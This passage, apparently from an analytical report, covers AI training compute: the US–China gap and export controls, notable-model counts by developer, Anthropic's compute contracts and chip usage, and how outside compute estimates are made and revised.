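| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory | December 2021 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 50% |
| Qwen-72B | Alibaba | November 2023 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 6% |
| GLM-4-Plus | Z.ai | August 2024 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 72% |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance | October 2024 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 50% |
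| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 7% |
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | April 2025 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3% |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 3% |

Chinese developers did not publish a model trained with clearly more compute than ERNIE 3.0 Titan until Qwen-72B, almost two years later. The record for training compute rose elevenfold over the same period.

The recovery in 2024 is partly uncertain because of the GLM-4-Plus estimate. If the method overestimated GLM-4-Plus as badly as it did DeepSeek-V2, the true figure is about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the 10²⁵ threshold. The Doubao-pro estimate is more reliable, since Epoch AI based it on the model's size and training data. It is half of Gemini 1.0 Ultra's compute, which is good evidence that at least one Chinese company could train on nearly the same scale as the leaders in 2024.

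A developer's reputation can have little to do with the size of its training runs. DeepSeek built R1, the reasoning model that alarmed American investors in January 2025, on top of DeepSeek-V3. Neither model took more than 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and at least 25 earlier models had taken more than that.

Epoch AI estimated from a January 2025 version of its database that training compute for the largest Chinese models grew 2.9-fold a year from late 2021, against 4.8-fold for the largest models from elsewhere. At that rate, Chinese models would have needed about two years to reach the level the others were already at, which implies a gap in compute of roughly eightfold (2.9 × 2.9). The gap was widening by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Epoch counted a model as Chinese if at least one of its developers had its headquarters in China. It selected models that were among the ten largest in their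 group on release, then excluded those that didn't handle language, which left 49 Chinese models and 60 others.

The lag shrinks to about a year and a half if the Chinese trend includes a sudden jump in April 2021, with growth of 3.5-fold a year after it. Chinese growth is slower in every version. When only the largest model in each group is used, it is 3.1-fold a year, compared with 4.2-fold for the other group.

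By September 2025, the largest known Chinese model had used about a fourteenth as much training compute as Grok 4. Part of that gap was due to xAI's lead over other US developers, as the same model had used about a sixth of the higher estimate of GPT-4.5's compute. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the gap in training compute between the United States and China had grown, "though not dramatically so". It also thought that Grok 3, Grok 4 and probably Doubao-pro had performed poorly for the compute they used. If so, the largest models in both countries were weaker than their training compute suggests.

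Chinese models are closer to American ones in ability than in training compute. Since 2023, they have trailed by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index of test results. One reason may be that Chinese companies train on the outputs of rival models, as Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing with Claude. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that this could cut the compute a company needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

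### Export controls and other explanations

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The obvious explanation for the smaller Chinese runs is that developers could not get enough chips, and the figures on computing power are consistent with this. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, or about seven to one. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage at about 16 to one. These estimates differ widely, but either advantage is large enough to matter.

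Chinese researchers describe the same shortage. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American labs have 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Epoch AI points out that American controls on chipmaking equipment raise the cost of mass-producing chips in China, and that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Anthropic also argues that compute is what holds Chinese labs back, but it competes with those labs and wants the controls tightened.

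The timing fits less well, because Epoch AI dates the slowdown in Chinese training compute to October 2021, a year before the first controls, and its alternative fit puts the start even earlier. ERNIE 3.0 Titan was already ten months old when the controls began. If the date is right, something else must have started the slowdown, though the controls can help explain why Chinese developers stayed behind.

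Lack of money is a plausible reason for the gap. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai together. Export controls also haven't fully cut off China's access to computing power. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, and Chinese companies can rent computing power through the cloud.

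Companies that faced no controls also fell far behind. Mistral's largest model in the table used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than Doubao-pro. Amazon, which owns one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips, had published no model that used more compute than Nova Pro, which used 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half as much as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

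## Who produced the most notable models?

Google produced 191 notable models between 2014 and 2025, more than twice as many as Meta, which came second with 86. OpenAI had 59, Microsoft 42 and Anthropic 13. In 2025 alone OpenAI came first, with 19 models to Google's 12.

These figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, the latest edition of an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The institute counts the models that Epoch AI marks as notable for their performance, citations, users, cost or place in history.

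### Counts by developer

The columns that end in 2024 come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) and the others from the 2026 edition. A dash means the developer was not among the 15 or 20 organisations listed.

| Developer | 2024 | 2025 | 2014–24 | 2014–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, including DeepMind | 7 | 12 | 187 | 191 |
| Meta | 4 | 3 | 82 | 86 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 19 | 36 | 59 |
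| Microsoft | – | – | 39 | 42 |
| Nvidia | 4 | 2 | 17 | 29 |
| Alibaba | 6 | 11 | 14 | 25 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 7 | – | 13 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 4 | – | – |
| xAI | – | 5 | – | – |

The text of the 2025 edition lists six Google models and four Alibaba models for 2024, but its chart shows seven and six. The table uses the chart's figures, which match those in Asia Business Daily's *Korea Listed Among 'Notable AI Models'... Regains Pride but Faces Investment Decline*.

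Google's totals include DeepMind's models for the whole period because Stanford HAI classifies DeepMind's research under Google. Epoch AI's data lists Google, Google Brain and Google DeepMind separately, but Stanford's published counts do not, so they give no combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic together produced 9% of the roughly 800 notable models since 2014 and 27% of the 95 from 2025.

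Microsoft had at most one notable model in 2025, because the shortest bars in that year's chart stand for one. DeepSeek had four, as did LG AI Research, a South Korean company that gets far less attention.

### Counts by sector and country

Universities released more notable models than companies until 2014. Industry's share reached 60% in 2023, 90% in 2024 (55 of 61 models) and 92% in 2025 (87 of 95). Only one model from 2025 came from academia alone.

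Part of the jump between 2023 and 2024 is probably an artefact. Stanford HAI found no notable academic models for 2024 but cautioned that this does not mean there were none, because academic work often takes years to gain recognition. Epoch AI's way of sorting models also favours industry, because it labels a model a collaboration only if at least 30% of the authors come from each side. A company paper with a few university authors therefore counts as industry. In 2025, Tsinghua University contributed to four notable models and the University of Illinois to three, although the academic total for that year was one.

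By country, the United States led in 2025 with 50 notable models, followed by China with 30 and South Korea with five. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. Stanford HAI reports in the 2026 edition that releases fell in every major region in 2025, although the 2025 edition had counted only 40 US and 15 Chinese models for 2024.

Both can be true because Epoch AI keeps adding older models. The 2025 edition reported a steep fall from 105 models in 2023 to 61 in 2024, but in the later edition the fall is from 119 to 98. The total for 2025 will probably rise too, so the small drop from 98 in 2024 to 95 in 2025 may disappear. Counts for 2026 are not yet usable. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* still labelled them incomplete in late November.

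A country's count of notable models can depend on whether someone asks for the list to be checked, and few developers have a government ministry to do that for them. After the 2026 edition came out, South Korea's science ministry asked Stanford HAI to check its list, and in April the ministry announced that the country's count would rise from five to eight, according to Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026).

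### Epoch AI's ranking of companies

A simple count treats every notable model as equal. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) tries to measure influence more directly by comparing companies on publications, citations, the size of their largest training runs, and how often the largest language models used their inventions. It counts DeepMind separately from the rest of Google.

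The publication data covered 66,175 papers from 2010 to June 2023, drawn from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. To avoid favouring old papers, the citation counts included only citations received in a paper's year of publication and the next three years.

| Company | Papers | Average citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 14,550 | 23 |
| Google outside DeepMind | 10,094 | 43 |
| Meta | 3,329 | 56 |
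| Baidu | 1,920 | 19 |
| DeepMind | 755 | 91 |
| OpenAI | 163 | 125 |

Google and Microsoft had the most total citations, but the ranking nearly reverses for average citations per paper. OpenAI published about one paper for every 89 of Microsoft's, but its papers drew more than five times as many citations on average. Chinese companies had low averages, except for SenseTime, which specialises in image recognition. According to the study, much Chinese research appears outside the venues that OpenAlex covers.

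OpenAI's figures are the least reliable because the sample is so small. OpenAlex had attributed only 81 papers to it and had missed the GPT-3 paper, so the team added 82 by hand. That raised OpenAI's total citations from about 13,000 to 20,000 but cut its yearly citations per author from 163 to 96, still about twice DeepMind's 47. A comparison with a second catalogue, Semantic Scholar, suggests that OpenAlex undercounts citations to OpenAI and DeepMind more than those to other companies, so correcting for this would widen their lead.

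To compare inventions, the team listed 26 methods used in language models, such as the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of them. It traced each method to the company that first published it, then checked which of the ten largest well-documented language models used it. Google's methods appeared 55 times, OpenAI's 19 and Meta's 13, with DeepMind next. Google ranked first because it had 14 methods on the list, while OpenAI had five and Meta three. On average, each of these three companies' methods appeared in about four of the ten models.

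Only one of the ten models, PaLM, was Google's own, so this is good evidence that other developers built on Google's work. OpenAI's place is less certain, because Meta moves ahead of it if the list leaves out prompting a model with examples, which is arguably not an invention. Cottier and colleagues call their choice of methods "somewhat arbitrary" and ask readers to treat this part of the results with particular caution. They also excluded GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 because the developers had published too little about them.

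The study ranked OpenAI first in training compute with GPT-4, followed by Google with PaLM 2 (7 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and Anthropic with Claude 2 (4 × 10²⁴ FLOP). It identified Google, OpenAI and Meta as the companies that did well on every measure. Anthropic was too new to appear in the publication data.

### Many models or large ones

The two kinds of evidence give similar results for Google but different results for almost every other developer. The next table compares each developer's share of the notable models since 2014 with its share of the growth in the training compute record since 2012. Several developers can share credit for one model, so the first column can add up to more than 100% across all developers.

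| Developer | Share of notable models | Share of growth in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Google, DeepMind and Google DeepMind | 24% | 57% |
| Meta | 11% | 1% |
| OpenAI | 7% | 14% |
| Microsoft | 5% | 1% |
| Nvidia | 4% | 4% |
| Anthropic | 2% | 0% |
| xAI | About 1% at most | 10% |

Meta has more notable models than OpenAI but added very little to the training compute record, while xAI added much more with only a handful of models. Anthropic is low on both measures. Microsoft has three times as many notable models as Anthropic, but by mid-2025 Anthropic had trained five models above 10²⁵ FLOP and Microsoft had trained none.

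Anthropic started in 2021 and by 2023 had trained one of the three largest known models. It was plainly a serious competitor, but neither its 13 notable models nor its zero share of the record reflects that.

### Where the counts are biased

Judging notability by citations favours companies that publish. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch et al., 2025) covers about 50,000 papers from ten leading conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of the papers with company funding were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. A firm like Google, which published thousands of papers in those years, had many chances to have a model counted as notable. Citations also take time to build up, which favours older models.

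Companies have since become less open. The share of conference papers with company funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Gnewuch and colleagues suspect that companies increasingly publish through their own channels, as OpenAI and Mistral mostly do. According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), the share of papers with a company author at five AI conferences has also fallen since peaking between 2018 and 2021. Companies working without outside partners wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but six of the top 100 of 2024, while their share of notable models kept growing.

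This bias against closed labs now seems weak, as OpenAI had 19 notable models in 2025. A model can also qualify through heavy use or training cost. The bias is stronger in the earlier years, when fewer models had millions of users and selection depended more on citations.

Between the two editions of the AI Index, the combined total of notable models for 2014 to 2020 fell from 345 to 321, while the total for 2021 to 2024 rose from 327 to 386. Google's count for 2014 to 2024 fell by eight and Nvidia's rose by ten. New additions explain the increases but not the decreases. Epoch AI's higher citation threshold would explain the decreases, since it removes older papers with a few thousand citations, but neither edition gives a reason.

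Counting variants of the same model also inflates the totals. For a family of related models, Epoch AI prefers to list the version that used the most compute, and adds others if it judges them notable in their own right. Google's PaLM and its further-trained versions account for at least four entries. All four LG AI Research models in the corrected Korean list have EXAONE in their names (Digital Today, 2026). Across Epoch AI's whole database, nearly one record in five lists another model that the developer started from.

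Epoch AI adds the most prominent releases within days but may take months to add others, and it covers language and image models more thoroughly than fields such as audio. Its data is therefore less likely to be missing models from developers that work mainly on chatbots.

### Counts and pace

The number of notable models is a poor guide to how fast AI is advancing. It fell from 119 in 2023 to 95 in 2025, while the training compute record grew about 185-fold between the start of 2023 and July 2025. A model can also qualify by being the best at one narrow task, so GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model, counts the same as GPT-4.

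Model counts are better evidence of who can compete. They show that universities have largely stopped producing leading models, and that Alibaba now releases them almost as often as Google. They also show how often a developer releases new models, which may put pressure on rivals. But a yearly total doesn't record who moved first, so it can't distinguish a developer that started a race from one that joined it.

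The adoption of a company's inventions comes closer to measuring pace, because it includes research that helped other companies build their models. By that measure, Google, excluding DeepMind, contributed more than any other company up to mid-2023. Its contributions included the Transformer, which OpenAI used to build GPT-3. The measure is hard to extend to later models because it relies on developers describing their methods. In 2025, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models.

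## Whose chips and money paid for the runs?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, and DeepMind used Google's. If each record run were credited to the owner of its chips, Google would have 57% of the growth in the training compute record since 2012, Microsoft would have 15%, and the three labs would have none. Nearly all of Microsoft's share would come from GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI trained on Microsoft's machines.

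### The main deals

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI rented its computing power from Microsoft. Ten months later OpenAI published GPT-3, trained on a cluster that Microsoft had supplied. Microsoft invested billions more in January 2023, two months before GPT-4 came out. Amazon agreed that September to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Google also bought a stake in the company.

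OpenAI has since added suppliers. By 2026 it rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, and had also signed with Google and Amazon. Anthropic relied on Amazon and Google until the end of 2025. Its largest site was an Amazon campus in Indiana with about 700,000 of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips.

In 2026 Anthropic began renting compute from a direct competitor, xAI, which holds the training compute record. xAI had become part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX and now goes by SpaceXAI. It agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, one of its two main data centres in Memphis. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic would pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second site, more than twice Anthropic's total compute bill for 2025.

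Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows how much these commitments have grown. The amounts in the table come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| Partner | Chips | Amount | Term | Trains rival models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google's TPUs, on lease | About $161 billion | Five-year leases | No |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes |
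| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | Yes |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Yes |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | Yes |
| Nscale | Nvidia | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | No |
| Lambda | Nvidia | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | No |
| AMD | AMD | Over $20 billion expected | From 2027 | No |

About $390 billion of this $657 billion, or 59%, would go to companies that train competing models. Anthropic expects to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on TPUs delivered between 2028 and 2031, which brings the total to about $800 billion. That total combines minimum payments with maximums that Anthropic may never reach. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the company's commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion.

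Anthropic can cancel the SpaceXAI contracts on 90 days' notice once their initial periods end in early 2027, but it owes Google and Amazon their minimums whether or not it uses the chips. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, an earlier draft of the prospectus put the deals' total at $518 billion or more, about 80% of which was non-cancelable or due regardless of use.

### Computing power at the end of 2025

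Chip ownership is a poor guide to which developer can use the most computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in it. A second dataset estimates how much computing power each developer uses for research, training and serving customers. It measures this in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. The estimates below are for December 2025 and come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

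| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 10% |

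OpenAI and Anthropic together used 48% of the five developers' total, or 74% with Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's estimate has the widest interval. At the low end of that interval, OpenAI and Anthropic's share would be 53%, and the share for all three would be 71%. At the high end, the shares would be 41% and 77%.

The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported of the three because the company has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses. Epoch AI converts that power into a number of chips using the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million, close to the power-based figure.

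The Anthropic estimate starts from a figure that OpenAI supplied. A memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts (billion watts), compared with 1.9 for OpenAI itself. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) sets out the calculation:

1,377 megawatts × 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt ≈ 1.19 million

The memo gives Anthropic about 74% of OpenAI's power, but OpenAI had reasons to overstate or understate its rival's capacity, and the spending figures don't fit that estimate well. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. The Indiana campus supports the memo's figure, since it alone held about 470,000 H100-equivalents. A second Amazon site in Mississippi,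 probably also for Anthropic, held another 200,000.

For Google DeepMind, the problem is dividing up Google's own chips. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, and Epoch AI assumes that 69% of them were installed and running. Google has said that about half its AI computing served its cloud business, which includes outside customers such as Anthropic as well as companies that pay for Gemini. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, or 46% overall:

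4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million

The 46% is largely guesswork, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 67%. As a rough check, Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line that consists mainly of shared AI research, compared with OpenAI's $19 billion on research and development. Google also pays less for each chip because it designs its own and doesn't pay a cloud company.

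It is also debatable which computing power counts as OpenAI's. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on chips that OpenAI can't redirect to research. Counting those chips might raise OpenAI's total by as much as a quarter.

OpenAI and Anthropic used a much smaller share of the world's chips. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, perhaps 16 million of those were running, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have used 18% of them, in line with the 15% to 20% that Epoch AI estimated in May 2026. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were running and the two companies' share was 24%. Google owned about a quarter of all the chips sold and Meta about a tenth. Much of the rest of the world's stock probably runs recommendation systems, image generators and the models of smaller developers.

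### Growth since 2023

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, power at year end | 0.2 GW | 0.6 GW | 1.9 GW |
| OpenAI, H100-equivalents at year end | 103,000 | 386,000 | 1.74 million |
| OpenAI, compute spending | – | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Anthropic, H100-equivalents at year end | – | 209,000 | 1.19 million |
| Anthropic, compute spending | $433 million | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion |
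| Google DeepMind, H100-equivalents at year end | – | 420,000 | 1.58 million |

OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold in two years, faster than its power use, which rose about ninefold, because newer chips do more work per watt. The 1.9 gigawatts it uses would supply about 1.5 million American homes. In 2025 its compute grew 4.5-fold and Anthropic's 5.7-fold, while the world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled.

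Anthropic's compute spending sped up again in 2026, rising from about $3.4 billion in the first quarter to $5.6 billion in the second and nearly $10 billion in the third. The third-quarter rate comes to almost $40 billion a year. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion in 2026. Epoch AI calculates that compute spending has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

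OpenAI and Anthropic's computing power can't grow faster than the industry's total supply for long. If the two companies started with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadrupled theirs every year while the total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five.

### How little goes to final training runs

OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024. Epoch AI divides this into $3 billion for training, $2 billion for research and $1.8 billion for serving customers. Denain and Wu put final runs at 9.6% of the training and research spending combined, so those runs cost about $480 million, or 7% of the total.

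GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of the spending. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. With 65,000 chips, 120 days and $2 an hour, the run would have cost about $370 million.

The breakdown relies on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. They also listed $1 billion of research compute as a cost spread over "multiple years", and Epoch AI assumed two. If it were three, the research bill would be $3 billion instead of $2 billion, and the final runs' share would fall to 8%.

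By 2025 OpenAI was dividing its compute about evenly between research and development and serving users. At Anthropic, by contrast, the share of the compute bill spent on serving customers fell from up to 44% in the first half of 2025 to at most 27% a year later. Tom's Hardware estimated from the prospectus that training, research and Claude's internal use took at least $5.9 billion of the $8.9 billion total.

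That $5.9 billion lumps final runs together with experiments, but Kaplan's statement that most of the 2026 Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP allows a rough guess at the size of one run. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for the number format usual in training. At 30% utilisation and $2 an hour, a run at Kaplan's limit would cost:

10²⁶ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $190 million

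This is about 3% of the six-month figure. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, and if the whole run had a utilisation of 10%, it would cost about $560 million, or 9% of that figure. Anthropic released several models in that time, so its final runs together cost more than this one run, though some of the models may have shared a base model.

Anthropic has also reported that about 6% of its research compute went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. Safety's share was 12% for research that AI systems did themselves. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work. Even so, most of the research compute at a company founded to make AI safe goes to making AI more capable, though its founders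 would say the safety work depends on this.

Final runs use so little of a developer's computing capacity that its stock of chips is a poor guide to the size of its largest model. At 30% utilisation, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have done all of Grok 4's training in about 11 days. Anthropic's would have needed 16 days and SpaceXAI's 32. SpaceXAI had the smallest stock of the five but had trained the largest known model.

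### Who was steering whom?

One reading of these deals is that the labs steered their backers' money. Microsoft and Amazon had the cash and chips to train very large models, but their own efforts stayed small, and they built data centres for OpenAI and Anthropic on a scale they didn't attempt for themselves. OpenAI also changed how much other companies spent. Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, and Google's leaders saw ChatGPT as a threat to the survival of their search business.

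The other reading is that the labs could not have grown so large without their backers. OpenAI's 2024 revenue was about $3.7 billion, little more than half its compute bill. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.5 billion, against a compute bill of $6.8 billion. The labs needed investors and suppliers, who could have refused, to cover the difference.

Guarantees from backers help Anthropic finance its compute at lower interest rates. Lenders have committed $34.5 billion to buy TPUs that Anthropic will lease for five years, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Broadcom, which profits from the sale of the chips, has promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the supported debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unsupported $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. The gap overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the lenders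 it protects are also repaid first. Google gives similar support to about $15 billion of loans for data centres that Anthropic will use. Still, some investors lent without a guarantee, and much of the money was in place before Anthropic's revenue took off in 2026.

The first reading fits Microsoft and Amazon better than it fits Google. Google set training compute records with its own researchers before it bought DeepMind and for years afterwards, so it would very likely have trained large models without any of the three labs. Meta and xAI also paid to train their own large models. It is much less clear that Microsoft would have paid for a run as large as GPT-4 without OpenAI, and nothing it has published since suggests it was planning one.

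In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute, so its customers could now pay for the chips. It still depends on its suppliers, and it warns investors that they may put their own computing needs first and can learn about its plans from its orders. To reduce that dependence, it has started a programme, Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide the land, power and buildings and Anthropic leases the capacity from them. Forlini reports that the company expects this to make up a growing share of its compute.

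## How far can the figures since 2023 be trusted?

Estimates of training compute since 2023 are good enough to identify the few largest runs, such as GPT-4 and Grok 3, but they are a poor guide to the size of most other leading models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models, and in December 2026 Anthropic revealed that outside estimates for Claude had usually been too high. Compute also explains less of a model's ability than it used to, because developers now make large gains with methods that use little extra compute.

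### Working from the outside

If a developer publishes a model's parameter count and the amount of text it trained on, researchers can estimate the training compute with a simple multiplication. Otherwise they start from leaks, hardware, prices or test scores, each of which requires more guesses.

The figure for GPT-4 rests on a leak. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, examined leaked data suggesting that OpenAI used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in the number format usual for training. With 95 days and a utilisation of 33%, the total is

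25,000 chips × 8.2 million seconds × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.33 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This matches Epoch AI's figure. The leaked range of training days and the usual utilisation of 30% to 50% give 1.8 to 3.4 × 10²⁵. This is narrow compared with the ranges for recent models, but it assumes that the leak was accurate.

The inputs for GPT-4.5 are less certain. Assuming 30% utilisation, the numbers of chips and days that Epoch AI used to estimate the model's training cost imply between 9 × 10²⁵ and 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The figure in Epoch AI's table of notable models is near the middle of that range, and the figure in its broader list is below the range.

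Prices give a less direct estimate. Vladimir Nesov, who posts compute estimates on LessWrong, took Anthropic's profit margin on serving users as a clue to how large its Claude Opus 4 models were. Nesov settled on about 650 billion parameters in use for each token, and assumed 120 tokens of training text per parameter. At six FLOP per parameter per token, pretraining then takes

6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion) ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

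The parameter count enters this formula twice, because larger models normally train on more text. Overestimating the model's size by 40% therefore makes the compute estimate almost double the true figure.

### Anthropic's correction

Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. Their statement gave outsiders a rare chance to check guesses about training compute. According to IT之家, McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, though he cannot see their figures. If he is right, estimates based on test scores will consistently be too high for Claude, because that method attributes gains from better techniques to extra compute.

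Nesov revised the Opus estimate within hours, in a reply to backslashN. The new guess is 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the same formula, a quarter of the old figure. Nesov chose the new inputs to fit the disclosure, so their agreement with it doesn't confirm them. The revision does show that an estimate based on plausible assumptions could be wrong by a factor of four, even for one of the best-known models of the year.

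Anthropic gave no total for any single model. Nesov thinks that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably fell under the limit, and that the Mythos and Fable models and perhaps Opus 5.5 did not. For Fable 5, Nesov uses a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would be about 60% of Grok 4's total. Anthropic also did not say which kind of operation it counted. Chips work on 8-bit numbers at least twice as fast as on 16-bit ones, so the same chips running for the same time can produce very different FLOP totals depending on the format.

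The statement covers only models that Anthropic released in 2026, and most published estimates for Claude are older. The highest-ranked of these older estimates is Epoch AI's 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025. Even if that figure were 2.8 times too high, Opus 4 would still rank fourth among the largest known models of September 2025. Lower in the rankings, where many models have similar estimates, a correction of that size could move a Claude model several places.

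A lower estimate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training compute makes Anthropic's zero share of growth more likely to be correct. Anthropic could have set a record in mid-2024 only if Gemini 1.0 Ultra used much less compute than Epoch AI estimates and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used more than GPT-4o.

Anthropic could still set a record soon. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Nesov guesses that this run will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times as much as Grok 4 used.

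### Why ability no longer follows compute

According to a 2025 article by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team, when the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, and more compute reliably meant a better model. The article describes several methods that have since weakened the link between compute and model quality.

The most important of these methods is reinforcement learning on problems that require long reasoning. OpenAI probably built o1 on GPT-4o. On a test of graduate-level science questions, o1 scored 77% and GPT-4o scored 48%. On hard competition mathematics, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI thinks that the extra training took less than 10% of the compute of GPT-4o's pretraining, and that the same amount of additional pretraining would have made almost no difference. Part of the gain came from letting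 o1 spend longer on each question, which uses compute after training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 10% to 71% on a mathematics contest after reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as pretraining its base model.

This gap between the compute used and the benefit gained probably narrowed as developers scaled the method up. In 2025 the compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, a method that starts at a tenth of pretraining compute matches it within five months, and from then on it clearly raises the total.

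Distillation hides compute in a different way. A small model is trained to copy the outputs of a larger one, and so gains much of its ability with much less compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the model it copied while using 3% of the training compute. Meta trained its two released Llama 4 models this way, using the much larger Behemoth. Developers also use strong models to write training text for weaker ones or to grade their answers. Epoch AI's totals include pretraining and later training but exclude uses such as generating synthetic data.

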